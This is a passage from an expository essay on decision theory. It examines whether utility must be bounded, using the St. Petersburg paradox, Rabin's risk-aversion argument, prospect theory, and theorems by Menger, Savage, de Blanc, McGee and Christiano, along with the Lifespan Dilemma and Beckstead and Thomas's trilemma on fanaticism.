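So a person with logarithmic utility would bid much as real people do, even though logarithmic utility is unbounded. The same person would give up a certain $2 for a one-in-a-million chance of a large enough prize and $1 otherwise. The prize would have to exceed 2^1,000,000 dollars, a number with 301,030 digits. No laboratory could offer that much, so someone with logarithmic utility could take part in all these experiments without being identified as a fanatic.

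Hayden and Platt reject diminishing returns as an explanation because people offered more per game when they could play 10, 100 or 1,000 times. They assume that someone with diminishing returns would offer less per game as the winnings accumulated. But the logarithmic bidder values one unlimited game at $2 and two together at $4.82, or $2.41 each, because a good result in one game can make up for a bad result in the other.

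A better objection is that this calculation treats the prize as the bidder's entire fortune. Daniel Bernoulli applied the logarithm to a person's total wealth. For someone with $10,000, that makes the ten-toss game worth about $5.93, far more than most people bid. In the Magdeburg experiment, his method could explain why someone with less than about €1,665 turned down the nine-toss game. But it could explain refusing the five-toss game only for someone with less than about €63, and nearly half the participants refused that game.

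### What small bets would imply

The economist Matthew Rabin showed that this difficulty extends beyond the logarithm. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000), he considers someone who maximises expected utility and, however rich they are, refuses a coin toss that would lose them $100 or win them $110. Many people would refuse this bet. But if this person refuses because extra wealth is worth less and less to them, they must also refuse a coin toss that would lose them $1,000 or win them any sum, however large.

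To see why the implications are so extreme, let W be the person's current wealth. If they refuse, the $110 above W adds no more utility than the $100 below W, so on average each dollar they could win is worth at most 10/11 as much as each dollar they could lose. Because dollars become less valuable as wealth rises, the dollar at W + 110 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the dollar at W − 100. The person would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, so the value of a dollar falls by at least this factor with every $210 they gain. All the money they could ever gain is therefore worth at most

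210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210 × 11 = 2,310

times as much as a dollar is worth to them now.

This ceiling follows from the refusal to bet $100 alone. It would make a billion dollars less attractive than $2,310 with each dollar valued as it is today. Almost anyone would rather have the billion, so diminishing returns can't be why they refuse the small bet.

Rabin also considers a person who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 only while their lifetime wealth is below $350,000, since few people may refuse that bet at every level of wealth. Even if this person's utility rises in a straight line above $350,000, at $340,000 they would have to refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670.

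Rabin thinks loss aversion is a better explanation. People dislike losing $100 more than they like winning $100, and they often judge each bet separately instead of considering what it adds to their wealth. Someone might refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200, but they would surely accept a hundred such bets together. The hundred bets make $5,000 on average and lose money about once in 2,300 times.

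Rabin's argument doesn't show that utility is unbounded. Someone whose utility levels off only at a trillion dollars should be almost neutral about risking $100, and so should a reasonably well-off person with logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling. If both refuse the bet, they refuse for the same reason, which has nothing to do with a ceiling. A ceiling on the utility of money, like one on the value of a person's own future, also would not limit how much other people's lives can count.

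### Giving small chances too much weight

Much of the research on gambling indicates that people overvalue long shots, although the evidence so far might suggest the opposite. People often give small probabilities too much weight, which could help explain why they buy lottery tickets that cost more than they pay back on average.

Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, represents this with a function that converts probabilities into weights. A probability p receives the weight

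w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

and the theory values a gain of x at x^α. Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88 and γ at 0.61 from people's choices. With these figures, a one-in-a-thousand chance gets about 14 times its proportional weight, and a one-in-a-million chance gets about 219 times.

The St. Petersburg game then becomes infinitely valuable again, as Blavatskyy (2005), in *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?*, pointed out. Take the standard version, with its prize of $2ⁿ on toss n. In cumulative prospect theory, the weight of a prize is the weight of the chance of winning at least that much, minus the weight of the chance of winning more. Here those chances are 2^(1−n) and 2^(−n). When p is small, w(p) is close to p^0.61, so the prize on toss n has a weight of about 0.53 × 2^(−0.61n). Its value is 2^(0.88n), so it adds about

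0.53 × 2^(−0.61n) × 2^(0.88n) = 0.53 × 2^(0.27n)

to the total. Each prize far down the list adds about 21% more than the one before, and the sum grows without limit. Someone who chose in this way would pay any price to play.

This is entirely due to the extra weight on small probabilities. If the person used the true probabilities with the same value function, the prize on toss n would add only 2^(−0.12n). These amounts shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, and the game would be worth about $16.

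In general, the price is finite only if α is smaller than γ. Blavatskyy collected estimates from eight studies and found that α was smaller in just two. *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox* (Rieger and Wang, 2006) proves that a gamble's subjective value can be infinite even when its expected value is finite. For instance, a game that pays 1.8ⁿ dollars instead of 2ⁿ has an expected value of $9, but its subjective value is infinite under Tversky and Kahneman's estimates.

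Rieger and Wang show that putting a ceiling on the value function would prevent this by making the value of every gamble finite. They also propose a weighting function that doesn't become infinitely steep near zero, which keeps the value finite for any gamble with a finite expected value, even if the value function has no ceiling. Since nobody offers an infinite price, the fitted formula must be wrong at extreme odds, but we can't tell from low bids whether the mistake is in the weights or in the values.

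If people did overweight a mugger's odds in this way, their refusal would be harder to explain. Bostrom's Pascal would give his 10⁻¹⁶ chance a weight of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, 1.7 million times too much. With α at 0.88, he would find the offer of 10¹⁸ happy days as attractive as about eight million happy days for certain, instead of the hundred that Bostrom calculated. If he believed the offer and still refused it, the ceiling on his utility would have to be 1.7 million times lower than the ceiling inferred from the true probability. However, a formula fitted to ordinary gambles may not work at such odds.

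Overweighting is hard to reconcile with Neugebauer's conclusion that people ignore chances below 1 in 32. The difference may be partly due to how people encounter the prize. A lottery advertises its jackpot, but the largest prizes in the St. Petersburg game are at the far end of a list. Neugebauer also mentions experiments by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, in which people who hadn't seen a rare event happen didn't bet on it. A mugger is like a lottery in that he starts by naming the prize.

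### An experiment that could detect a ceiling

A more direct test would be to ask people to choose between saving a few lives for certain and a tiny chance of saving very many, but no published survey appears to have done this. The examples in the literature are thought experiments. *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that certainly saves one person with one that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) compares saving one life with funding research that has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. We can guess how most people would answer, but that guess wouldn't show how their answers would change with the numbers.

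In the St. Petersburg game, the probability halves whenever the prize doubles, so bids can't separate their effects. If a bidder pays nothing extra for a 1-in-1,024 chance of $1,024, the chance may be too small to interest them, or the additional money may mean too little to them. An experiment would need to vary the probability and the prize independently to tell these explanations apart.

Suppose the experimenters kept the chance of winning at one in a thousand and increased the prize tenfold each time. If people's utility reached a ceiling within the range of prizes, the amount they would pay would level off. If their utility were logarithmic, the amount would keep rising by roughly equal steps. People who ignored one-in-a-thousand chances would pay nothing for any of the prizes.

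The experimenters could then keep the prize the same and make the chance ten times smaller. Someone who maximised expected utility would pay about a tenth as much, whether or not their utility had a ceiling, as long as the payments were small compared with their wealth. Cumulative prospect theory, with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, predicts that people would pay about a fifth as much. Someone who ignored chances below some threshold would pay nothing once the chance fell below it.

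Participants would also have to believe the offer, which nobody had reason to do when Freeman asked for dollars through PayPal. For cash prizes, the experimenters could hand out tickets in an established public lottery. For prizes measured in lives, they could offer a donation large enough to save the stated number of people, with an insurer committed in advance to paying it and a public draw to decide the result. They should also ask participants how likely they thought it was that a winning ticket would be honoured. Otherwise, if the amounts people paid levelled off, we wouldn't know whether they had stopped caring about larger prizes or had stopped believing in them.

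## Theorems on unbounded utility

We can't tell from the gambling experiments whether anyone's utility has a ceiling. But there is a mathematical argument that a rational person's utility must have one, however they would respond to a mugger. If utility is unbounded, some gambles have infinite expected utility, and several theorems show how hard it is to have consistent preferences about them.

### Menger's construction

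Daniel Bernoulli's logarithm makes the usual St. Petersburg game worth only a modest sum. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, bigger prizes restore the paradox, a point it credits to Karl Menger's work of 1934. Suppose someone's utility function has no upper bound. Then for every whole number n, there is some prize with a utility of at least 2ⁿ. Toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and give the person that prize if this takes n tosses. The chance of needing exactly n tosses is 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected utility is at least

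½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite.

For someone whose utility is the base-2 logarithm of their winnings in dollars, a prize of 2^(2ⁿ) dollars has a utility of 2ⁿ. The first four prizes are $4, $16, $256 and $65,536. The fifth is about $4.3 billion, and the sixth is about $18 quintillion, far more than all the wealth in the world. If utility rises more slowly than the logarithm, the prizes must grow even faster, but they exist as long as utility is unbounded. If utility is bounded, the construction fails because no prize has a utility of 2ⁿ once n is large enough.

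Infinite expected utilities are hard to compare. Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game always yields one more unit of utility than the St. Petersburg game, so it is obviously better, yet both have infinite expected utility. Colyvan proposed comparing games by adding up the differences between them, outcome by outcome, which correctly ranks the Petrograd game one unit higher. But suppose one game includes a St. Petersburg game as a bonus for heads on the second toss, and another includes it for heads on the third. The first is better because its bonus is more likely, but Colyvan's method requires subtracting infinity from infinity, which is undefined.

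If utility has neither a ceiling nor a floor, a gamble may have no expected utility at all. In Harris Nover and Alan Hájek's Pasadena game, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units if the first heads comes on an odd-numbered toss n, and loses 2ⁿ/n if n is even. Added up in the order of the tosses, the expected utility is

1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …,

or about 0.69. If we take the same terms in a different order, with two losses after each win, the total is about 0.35. Other orders give any total we like, and nothing in the game tells us which order is correct.

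### Savage's seventh axiom

An infinite expected utility is not a contradiction in itself, but it may conflict with the axioms of rational choice, depending on which gambles the axioms cover. The basic form of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. Every such gamble has a finite expected utility, even for someone with the unbounded utility function u(n) = n, so this person can satisfy all the axioms.

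Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives a person's probabilities as well as their utilities from their preferences. In this theory, an option is any assignment of an outcome to each possible state of the world, including assignments with infinitely many different outcomes. Peter Fishburn proved in *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) that anyone who obeys Savage's seven axioms has a bounded utility function. He credited Savage with the essentials of the proof.

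The key axiom is the seventh, P7, which extends the theory from options with finitely many outcomes to those with infinitely many. Roughly, it requires that if you prefer option f to every possible outcome of option g, then f is at least as good as g.

To see how P7 rules out unbounded utility, let f be Menger's gamble, with prizes that increase with each toss. Replacing every prize after toss N with the smallest prize can't improve the gamble, but the result is still worth more than N. Since N can be as large as we like, f is better than any single prize. Now let g be the same gamble with a better prize for heads on the first toss. Then g is better than f, because it gives you more half the time and the same the rest of the time. But f is better than every individual prize in g, so P7 implies that f is at least as good as g.

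A reader of *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* thought P7 was self-evident, then began to doubt it after comparing a St. Petersburg ticket bought for $1 with the same ticket bought for $2. Buying the ticket for $2 is better than any single payout from buying it for $1, so P7 implies that paying $2 can't be worse than paying $1.

P7 is convincing because ordinary gambles are never better than every prize they could give you. Menger's gamble is better than every prize it could give you, so someone with unbounded utility has a reason to restrict the axiom or exclude such gambles from the theory. *Utility need not be bounded* describes a revision of Savage's axioms that allows unbounded utility along with the better-behaved infinite games. Fishburn's proof therefore leaves us to choose whether to give up unbounded utility or part of Savage's theory.

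### Why the agent doesn't need a mugger

Some agents can't avoid the problem by refusing to play Menger's game, because every action they take amounts to playing it. De Blanc (2018), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, first posted in 2007, considers an agent that doesn't know the rule its environment follows. The agent's actions are the rule's inputs, and the outputs determine the agent's utility. The agent has tried a finite number of inputs so far.

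De Blanc assumes that the agent gives some positive probability to every rule that fits its observations and that a computer program could carry out. Some program must be able to calculate a positive lower limit for each of these probabilities, even if the exact values can't be calculated. Solomonoff induction meets this condition, because a rule with a program L bits long gets a probability of roughly 2⁻ᴸ or more. De Blanc also assumes that the agent's utility is unbounded, and that its absolute value is at least as large as some unbounded function that a program can calculate. From these assumptions he proves that no untried action has a finite expected utility.

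The proof uses a function that grows too fast for any computable function to stay above it. Given an untried action and a list of all possible programs, let B(x) be the largest output that any of the first x programs gives for that action, ignoring programs that never finish. Suppose some computable function F were always larger than B. We could then write a program that finds its own position p in the list and outputs F(p). Since this program is among the first p, B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts the assumption. With a little more work, the same argument shows that B exceeds any given computable function infinitely often.

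We can turn each program into a hypothesis that fits all the agent's observations so far. Under that hypothesis, the untried action leads to an outcome whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the program's output. The conversion is mechanical, so the probabilities of these hypotheses can't shrink faster than some computable rate, whereas the largest utilities grow as fast as B. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have a utility larger in absolute value than 1 divided by their probability. Each of them changes the expected utility sum by at least 1, so the sum doesn't converge. If utility is bounded, the sum always converges.

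This result is closer to the mugging than Fishburn's proof is. Yudkowsky noticed a mismatch between the size of a number like 3^^^^3 and the short program that names it, and the theorem shows that this problem doesn't depend on Knuth's notation. With this kind of prior and unbounded utility, there are always hypotheses whose stakes grow faster than their probabilities shrink, and the agent has to consider them whether or not a stranger mentions them.

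It also undermines the usual conclusion that an agent of this kind should pay. The expected utilities of handing over the five dollars and of keeping them both fail to converge, so the agent has no reason to do either, or anything else.

One way to avoid this result is to give some computable hypotheses a probability of zero even though no observation has ruled them out. Another is to lower a hypothesis's probability as the stakes rise, as the leverage penalty does. If the penalty is strong enough to make the sum converge, no program can calculate a positive lower limit for the probabilities, because otherwise the theorem would apply. That may be acceptable, since Solomonoff's own prior isn't computable either. No person gives a positive probability to every computable rule, so the theorem is more worrying for the AI that Yudkowsky had in mind than for people.

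### McGee's bets

In "An Air-Tight Dutch Book" (1999), the philosopher Vann McGee argued that anyone with unbounded utility will accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. In *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky describes the bets in units of utility. McGee tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and each bet counts only if the first tails comes on one of two particular tosses.

| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected utility |
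|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 3 if it is on toss 2 | −½ + ¾ = ¼ |
| 2 | 4 if the first tails is on toss 2 | 9 if it is on toss 3 | −1 + 1⅛ = ⅛ |
| 3 | 10 if the first tails is on toss 3 | 21 if it is on toss 4 | −1¼ + 1 5/16 = 1/16 |
| 4 | 22 if the first tails is on toss 4 | 45 if it is on toss 5 | −1⅜ + 1 13/32 = 1/32 |

The series continues in the same way, and every bet is favourable. But if you accept all of them, you end up exactly 1 unit worse off no matter when the first tails comes. If it comes on toss 1, you lose 1 unit on the first bet. If it comes on toss 2, you win 3 on the first bet and lose 4 on the second. If it comes on toss 3, you win 9 and lose 10.

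If you stop after ten bets, you have a 1,023-in-1,024 chance of losing 1 unit and a 1-in-2,048 chance of winning 3,069 units, so your expected utility is just under +½. The prize becomes larger and less likely with each bet you accept, so a long finite series resembles a Pascal's Mugging that uses a coin. If you accept infinitely many bets, you lose 1 unit and have no chance of winning the prize.

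McGee couldn't do this to someone with bounded utility. If nothing is worth more than 1,000 units to you, he can't offer the ninth bet, which has a prize of 1,533 units. After eight bets you still have a positive expected utility and no guaranteed loss.

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* quotes a passage in which McGee accepted that no mortal can make infinitely many bets. But he wanted a standard of rationality that would be safe even for someone who faced infinitely many choices, and he thought it would be surprising if rationality depended on our having only finitely many.

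Yudkowsky would accept an enormous number of the bets and then stop. In *Trust in Bayes* he points out that the expected utility approaches +½ as you accept more bets but is −1 if you accept them all. So being willing to accept any finite number of them doesn't commit a rational person to accepting infinitely many. There is no best place to stop, but there is also no best number to name if someone offers to give you any whole number of dollars you name.

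Bounded utility doesn't protect you from every infinite series of offers. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Suppose staying in the Garden is worth 10 units to her and the whole apple is worth 1, so her utility never exceeds 11. Whichever other pieces she eats, she is better off eating the first one too, because one piece can't make the difference between finitely and infinitely many. The same is true of every other piece. If she therefore eats them all, she loses the Garden and is left with 1 unit instead of at least 10.

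Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve decides about all the pieces at once, she should judge each possible combination as a whole. If she has to decide about them one at a time and can't commit herself to stopping, that inability may ruin her even though each of her choices is rational. They think McGee's argument fails for the same reason, and they prefer not to require bounded utility. They imagine a Methuselah who would give up $1 for any chance above zero of living longer, provided the number of extra years was large enough. His preferences seem coherent to them, but can be represented only by an unbounded utility function.

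Neel Krishnaswami, who had sent Yudkowsky the paper, thought this missed McGee's point. We evaluate bets by their expected utility because we assume that a series of good bets is a good plan, but this assumption can fail when utility is unbounded. If we accept only the odd-numbered bets, their expected utilities add up to ⅓. But adding up the possible results of the plan instead gives −½ + ¾ − 1¼ + 1 5/16 − …, where the terms don't shrink towards zero, so the plan as a whole has no expected utility.

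This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to maximise expected utility in infinite cases, but it isn't evidence that a person who makes only finitely many bets is irrational.

### Christiano's proof

Christiano's 2022 proof shows that three conditions on preferences are incompatible. It requires neither a series of bets nor a utility function, and it closely resembles Beckstead and Thomas's argument from sequences of trades.

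- Antisymmetry: it is never true both that A is worse than B and that B is worse than A.
- Unbounded utilities: there is a baseline outcome D and an endless series of prizes X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, each more than twice as good as the last. That is, D is worse than an even chance of D or X₁, X₁ is worse than an even chance of D or X₂, X₂ is worse than an even chance of D or X₃, and so on.
- Dominance: suppose two gambles each lead to one of a series of further gambles, with the same probabilities. If every further gamble in the first series is worse than its counterpart in the second, the first gamble is worse than the second.

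For someone who values every happy day equally, D could be zero days and the prizes 1, 3, 9, 27 days and so on. That person would prefer a coin toss between three days and none to one day for certain.

Now consider the gamble

G = ½D + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + 1/16 X₃ + …,

where each fraction is the probability of the outcome beside it. We can also write it as

G = ½(½D + ½X₁) + ¼(½D + ½X₂) + ⅛(½D + ½X₃) + …

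We can check this by calculating the chance of each outcome. The chance of X₁ is ½ × ½ = ¼, the chance of X₂ is ¼ × ½ = ⅛, and so on. The chance of D is ½ × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = ½.

The two lines describe the same gamble, G, and we can compare them term by term. With probability ½, the first line gives D and the second gives an even chance of D or X₁, which is better than D. With probability ¼, the first gives X₁ and the second gives an even chance of D or X₂, which is better than X₁. The second line is better in every term, so by dominance G is worse than G. Antisymmetry rules this out, because if A and B are both G, then A is worse than B and B is worse than A.

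Christiano doesn't assume that the person can compare every pair of options, or even that their preferences are transitive. He thinks rejecting unbounded utilities is by far the easiest way out. But he notes that unbounded utilities only describe what somebody prefers, so it isn't clear that we are free to reject them.

One could instead give up dominance and hold, for example, that no gamble with an infinite expected value is better or worse than any other. Christiano finds this unsatisfying, because someone who already had such a gamble would not care about getting an extra dollar in every outcome, or about doubling the chance of every good result.

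He also has a second proof, which requires a weaker form of dominance and assumes that outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. Suppose a gamble offers 1 happy day with probability ½, 3 days of equally intense misery with probability ¼, 9 happy days with probability ⅛, 27 miserable days with probability 1/16, and so on. If we group the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, the groups contribute

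(½ − ¾) + (1⅛ − 1 11/16) + …,

and every group is negative. If we leave the first outcome on its own and group the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth and so on, we get

½ + (−¾ + 1⅛) + (−1 11/16 + 2 17/32) + …,

and every group is positive. So the gamble is a mixture of gambles that are all worse than nothing, and also a mixture of gambles that are all better than nothing. If a mixture of bad gambles must be bad and a mixture of good gambles must be good, this gamble is both.

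A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* made a similar observation about the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which seems to add up to plus or minus infinity depending on how we group the terms. We conclude that some series have no sum, not that there must be a largest integer, and the reader thought we should treat McGee's bets in the same way. The analogy also works for Christiano's second gamble, but someone who might receive this gamble would still have to decide whether to accept it, whereas mathematicians can decline to give a series a sum.

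### Paying not to know

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) trace the trouble to gambles that are better than any of their possible prizes, such as a St. Petersburg gamble with prizes in utility. But an outcome better than every prize would, if certain, be better than the gamble. So no possible outcome is exactly as good as the gamble.

People who have such preferences also violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if we divide the possibilities into a list, which may be infinite, and you would prefer option f to option g whichever one you learned was true, you should prefer f already.

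This violation can make it worth paying to remain ignorant. Suppose you have a ticket for a St. Petersburg gamble, and a stranger who knows the result will tell you what you have won unless you pay him $50. If you listen, he will then offer to exchange your prize for a ticket to a new gamble of the same kind, for $100. Whatever your prize is, it is finite, so you will want the new ticket. You therefore know that if you listen, you will end up with a ticket like the one you have now and $100 less. If you pay him to go away, you will keep your own ticket and lose only $50, so you pay, even though you could have listened for free and kept your prize.

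Someone with bounded utility wouldn't do this, because some prizes would be better than a new ticket, and they would keep one of those if they won it. Russell and Isaacs compare the behaviour to the mistakes people make when they violate the standard axioms in ordinary cases, such as choosing a plan that is certain to turn out worse or rejecting an expert's advice.

The theorems don't rule out infinite utilities as such. Suppose someone always prefers the option with the higher chance of heaven, and otherwise maximises a bounded utility function for earthly goods. For this person, no St. Petersburg gamble is better than all its prizes. This person can satisfy the infinite versions of the principles and still accept Pascal's Wager, which is a strange result for anyone who hoped the principles would rule out obsession with tiny probabilities.

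One reply is to limit the sure-thing principle to gambles that are not better than all their possible results. An unresolved St. Petersburg gamble is better than any result it could have, so the unrestricted principle implies that it is better than itself. It isn't surprising that a rule developed for simpler cases needs an exception here. But in the story about the stranger, you still lose $50 by paying for ignorance, even if the case counts as an exception.

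### Unbounded utility with improbable extremes

Another reply is to accept all the theorems but deny that we need preferences about the gambles in them. A commenter on Christiano's proof pointed out that the problem arises only when utility isn't integrable, meaning that the sum of each outcome's probability times the absolute value of its utility is infinite. If extreme outcomes are improbable enough, this sum is finite even when utility is unbounded.

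A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* gave an example. Suppose each planet in the universe is worth 1 unit, and the chance of there being exactly n planets is 2⁻ⁿ. There is no limit to how good the universe could be, but its expected utility is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + … = 2.

The person's expected utility remains finite when they learn something new. If they observe something they had given a probability of one in a million, their expected utility can rise to at most two million. It also remains finite if they mix any finite number of such gambles. Only an infinite mixture can make it infinite, and the basic von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't require us to allow infinite mixtures. If we exclude them, the person has no preferences about Christiano's gamble G, so dominance can't lead to a contradiction.

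This reply is weak because it requires extreme confidence that the universe doesn't contain a vast number of people. If you expect it to contain 10¹⁰⁰ people on average, the chance that it contains 3^^^3 or more can be at most 10¹⁰⁰/3^^^3. Yudkowsky criticised the leverage penalty for requiring similar confidence, which is harder to justify here because Hanson's argument gives you a reason to doubt that you decide the fate of a huge population, but no reason to doubt that one exists. Christiano made a similar point, and said that his own beliefs about the number of happy people lead to a divergent sum, as in the St. Petersburg game. He had become unhappy with unbounded utility more because of a practical problem than because of the impossibility results. When he made utility proportional to population and tried to estimate the value of faster technological progress, he couldn't get a coherent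 answer.

A stricter version of the reply allows only gambles with finitely many outcomes. This avoids the contradictions, but Christiano asks in what sense utility is still unbounded. If there are only finitely many conceivable outcomes, one of them is the best, so utility is bounded. If there are infinitely many but each decision involves only finitely many, he thinks the restriction is hard to maintain. A decision about how to raise a child influences every choice the child might later face. If there are infinitely many such choices, the parents' decision has infinitely many possible outcomes.

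### A finite mugging

The theorems all require infinitely many possible outcomes, but the mugging requires only a few. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal hands over his wallet because of an expected utility sum with only two terms, and their order doesn't affect the result.

Making utility integrable isn't enough to keep Pascal from paying either. His expected utility from paying is then finite but still depends almost entirely on one remote possibility. He refuses only if large rewards are improbable enough to make that expected utility negative, which is a stronger condition than integrability.

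A bound on utility doesn't by itself guarantee that Pascal will refuse to pay. None of the theorems implies anything about how high the bound is, and if it is high enough, he will still hand over his wallet.

An agent with unbounded utility can pay the mugger without violating any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, as long as he considers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. No finite set of choices between such gambles will reveal an inconsistency in his preferences. So someone who thinks he is wrong to pay has to object to his preferences themselves, or to the probability he gives the mugger's story.

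## Sequences of trades that lead to fanaticism

Yudkowsky thinks that nobody has to give up a preference because an argument shows that it leads to losing bets. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* he considers McGee's claim that anyone with unbounded utility will accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss, and replies that "The utility function is not up for grabs." He loves life without any upper limit, and if his way of making decisions causes him to lose, he will look for one that serves this preference better.

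Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about Newcomb's Problem. A superintelligence shows you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. It has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open box. The dominant decision theory recommends taking both boxes, and people who follow it get $1,000. Yudkowsky concludes that something is wrong with the theory. Nobody would defend it by deciding to prefer $1,000 to a million, and he thinks bounding your utility to escape McGee's bets would be equally backward.

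The comparison assumes that we know our preferences about enormous lifespans as well as we know that a million dollars is better than a thousand. A utility function summarises a vast number of choices, and most of us have considered only a few of them. If our opinions about those few conflict, at least one is mistaken, and it could be the opinion that extra life always matters as much as it did before.

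Yudkowsky says there is no number of years N for which he would rather have an 80.0001% chance of living N years than an 80% chance of living forever plus a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years. This preference doesn't imply that his utility is unbounded, as he thinks it does. Suppose that the utility of a finite life never exceeds 1 and that living forever has a utility of 2. An 80% chance of living forever is then worth 1.6, while an 80.0001% chance of any finite life is worth at most 0.800001, so someone with this bounded utility function would share Yudkowsky's preference. To show that he values finite lives without limit, he would have to say that he would give up any finite life for a tiny chance of a long enough one, which is much harder to say.

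### The Lifespan Dilemma

The cryptographer Wei Dai used this consequence to argue against unbounded utility. If the utility of a lifespan has no limit, you must be willing to trade an 80% chance of some very long life for a 1/3^^^3 chance of some even longer one. Yudkowsky agreed that this follows. In *The Lifespan Dilemma* he made the problem worse by finding a series of small, attractive trades that leads from the first gamble to one with a tiny chance of survival.

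You begin with an 80% chance of living 10^(10¹⁰) years and a 20% chance of dying within an hour. For a penny, a stranger offers to raise the lifespan to 10^(10^(10¹⁰)) years and multiply your chance of getting it by 0.999999, which reduces it to 79.99992%. You accept. He keeps making the same kind of offer, now for free, and you keep accepting. After about 2.3 billion offers, the lifespan is a tower of tens 2.3 billion layers high, and your chance of getting it is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The stranger then offers to restore your original gamble for another penny. If you pay, you will have spent two cents to end up with the gamble you started with.

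Yudkowsky makes the prizes grow this fast to tempt even people who value each extra year less than the last. If your utility is the logarithm of your lifespan, the first trade still raises your utility from 10¹⁰ to 10^(10¹⁰).

One reader wrote a dialogue in which the human asks whether they could kill themselves if such a long life became unbearable, and learns that they could not. Fear of endless misery might well make people back out, but someone with that fear should refuse the first trade, and the puzzle is about people who find the early trades attractive. We could also avoid the problem by making the prize a number of other people's lives.

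### Where different people stop

Beckstead and Thomas use less extreme numbers. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then repeatedly offers to multiply the years by ten in exchange for a 0.1% cut in the chance that the ticket works. After t trades, the ticket promises 10ᵗ years with a probability of 0.999ᵗ. After 1,000 trades, it has a 37% chance of working. After 23,000 trades, it promises 10²³⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance is about one in 10 billion. The person makes 50,000 trades in an hour and dies that night.

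For someone with u(n) = n, each trade multiplies expected utility by 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so they never have a reason to stop trading.

Someone with u(n) = n/(n + k) does stop trading. Once n reaches 999k, its utility is 0.999, and no larger prize can make up for a 0.1% cut in probability. If n is in days and k is 10,000, that point is again about 27,000 years. The fifth trade takes them past it, to a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years, so they refuse the sixth, however large a prize the devil offers.

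The table shows where several people would stop if the devil always multiplied the years by ten.

| Utility of n more happy days | Trades accepted | Years promised | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|---|
| n/(n + 10,000) | 5 | 100,000 | 99.5% |
| n/(n + 10²⁰) | 21 | 10²¹ | 97.9% |
| The number of zeros in the number of years | 999 | 10⁹⁹⁹ | 37% |
| n, ignoring chances below 1 in 100,000 | 11,507 | 10¹¹⁵⁰⁷ | About 1 in 100,000 |
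| n | All of them | No limit | Falls towards zero |

The height of the bound matters much less here than it does in the mugging. Because the prize grows tenfold with each trade, raising k from 10⁴ to 10²⁰ delays the refusal by only 16 trades. The person still has an excellent chance of a very long life at that point. The person who counts zeros has an unbounded utility function and stops only because the devil's prizes grow too slowly. If the devil exponentiated the years, as Yudkowsky's stranger does, this person would keep trading.

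Ignoring tiny chances helps surprisingly little. It protects people from a mugger, because the odds of his offer are below the threshold from the start. But the devil starts with certainty, and people who give full weight to every chance above the threshold will accept his trades until their odds reach it. They refuse only when they are already almost certain to die.

### Three ways out, and their costs

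Beckstead and Thomas generalize the story into a trilemma. If a person isn't timid, a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for a slight fall in its probability. The devil can then offer a series of tickets, each better than the one before, that lowers the probability from certainty to as close to zero as he likes. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the certain good the person started with. Beckstead and Thomas call accepting this recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. So we have to accept recklessness, accept timidity or give up transitivity.

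The proof doesn't use expected utility, so rejecting expected utility theory isn't enough to avoid its conclusion. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk, for example, a person who dislikes risk gives a probability p a lower weight, r(p). Suppose r(p) = p², so that a 1% chance counts as one in 10,000. Each of the devil's trades now multiplies the value of the ticket by 0.999² × 10, or about 9.98, and a person with u(n) = n still accepts them all.

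**Timidity.** The bounded person in the table refuses to swap a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years for a 99.4% chance of any number of years. Some people will accept this refusal, since 100,000 years is a lot to lose. Beckstead and Thomas therefore give a case in which the good outcome is unlikely to begin with and very little is at risk.

A raffle gives you a 10% chance of activating a machine that will save 1,000 people. You can improve the machine so that it saves 10,000, but it will then have a 1% failure rate, and if it fails it will save 999. A second improvement raises the number saved to 100,000 if the machine works and lowers it to 998 if it fails. Each improvement seems worth having, because an activated machine will almost certainly save ten times as many people and at worst save one fewer. After 1,000 improvements, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people if it works and nobody if it fails.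 You now have a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people instead of a 10% chance of saving 1,000. A timid person who prefers the original 10% chance must reject one of the improvements.

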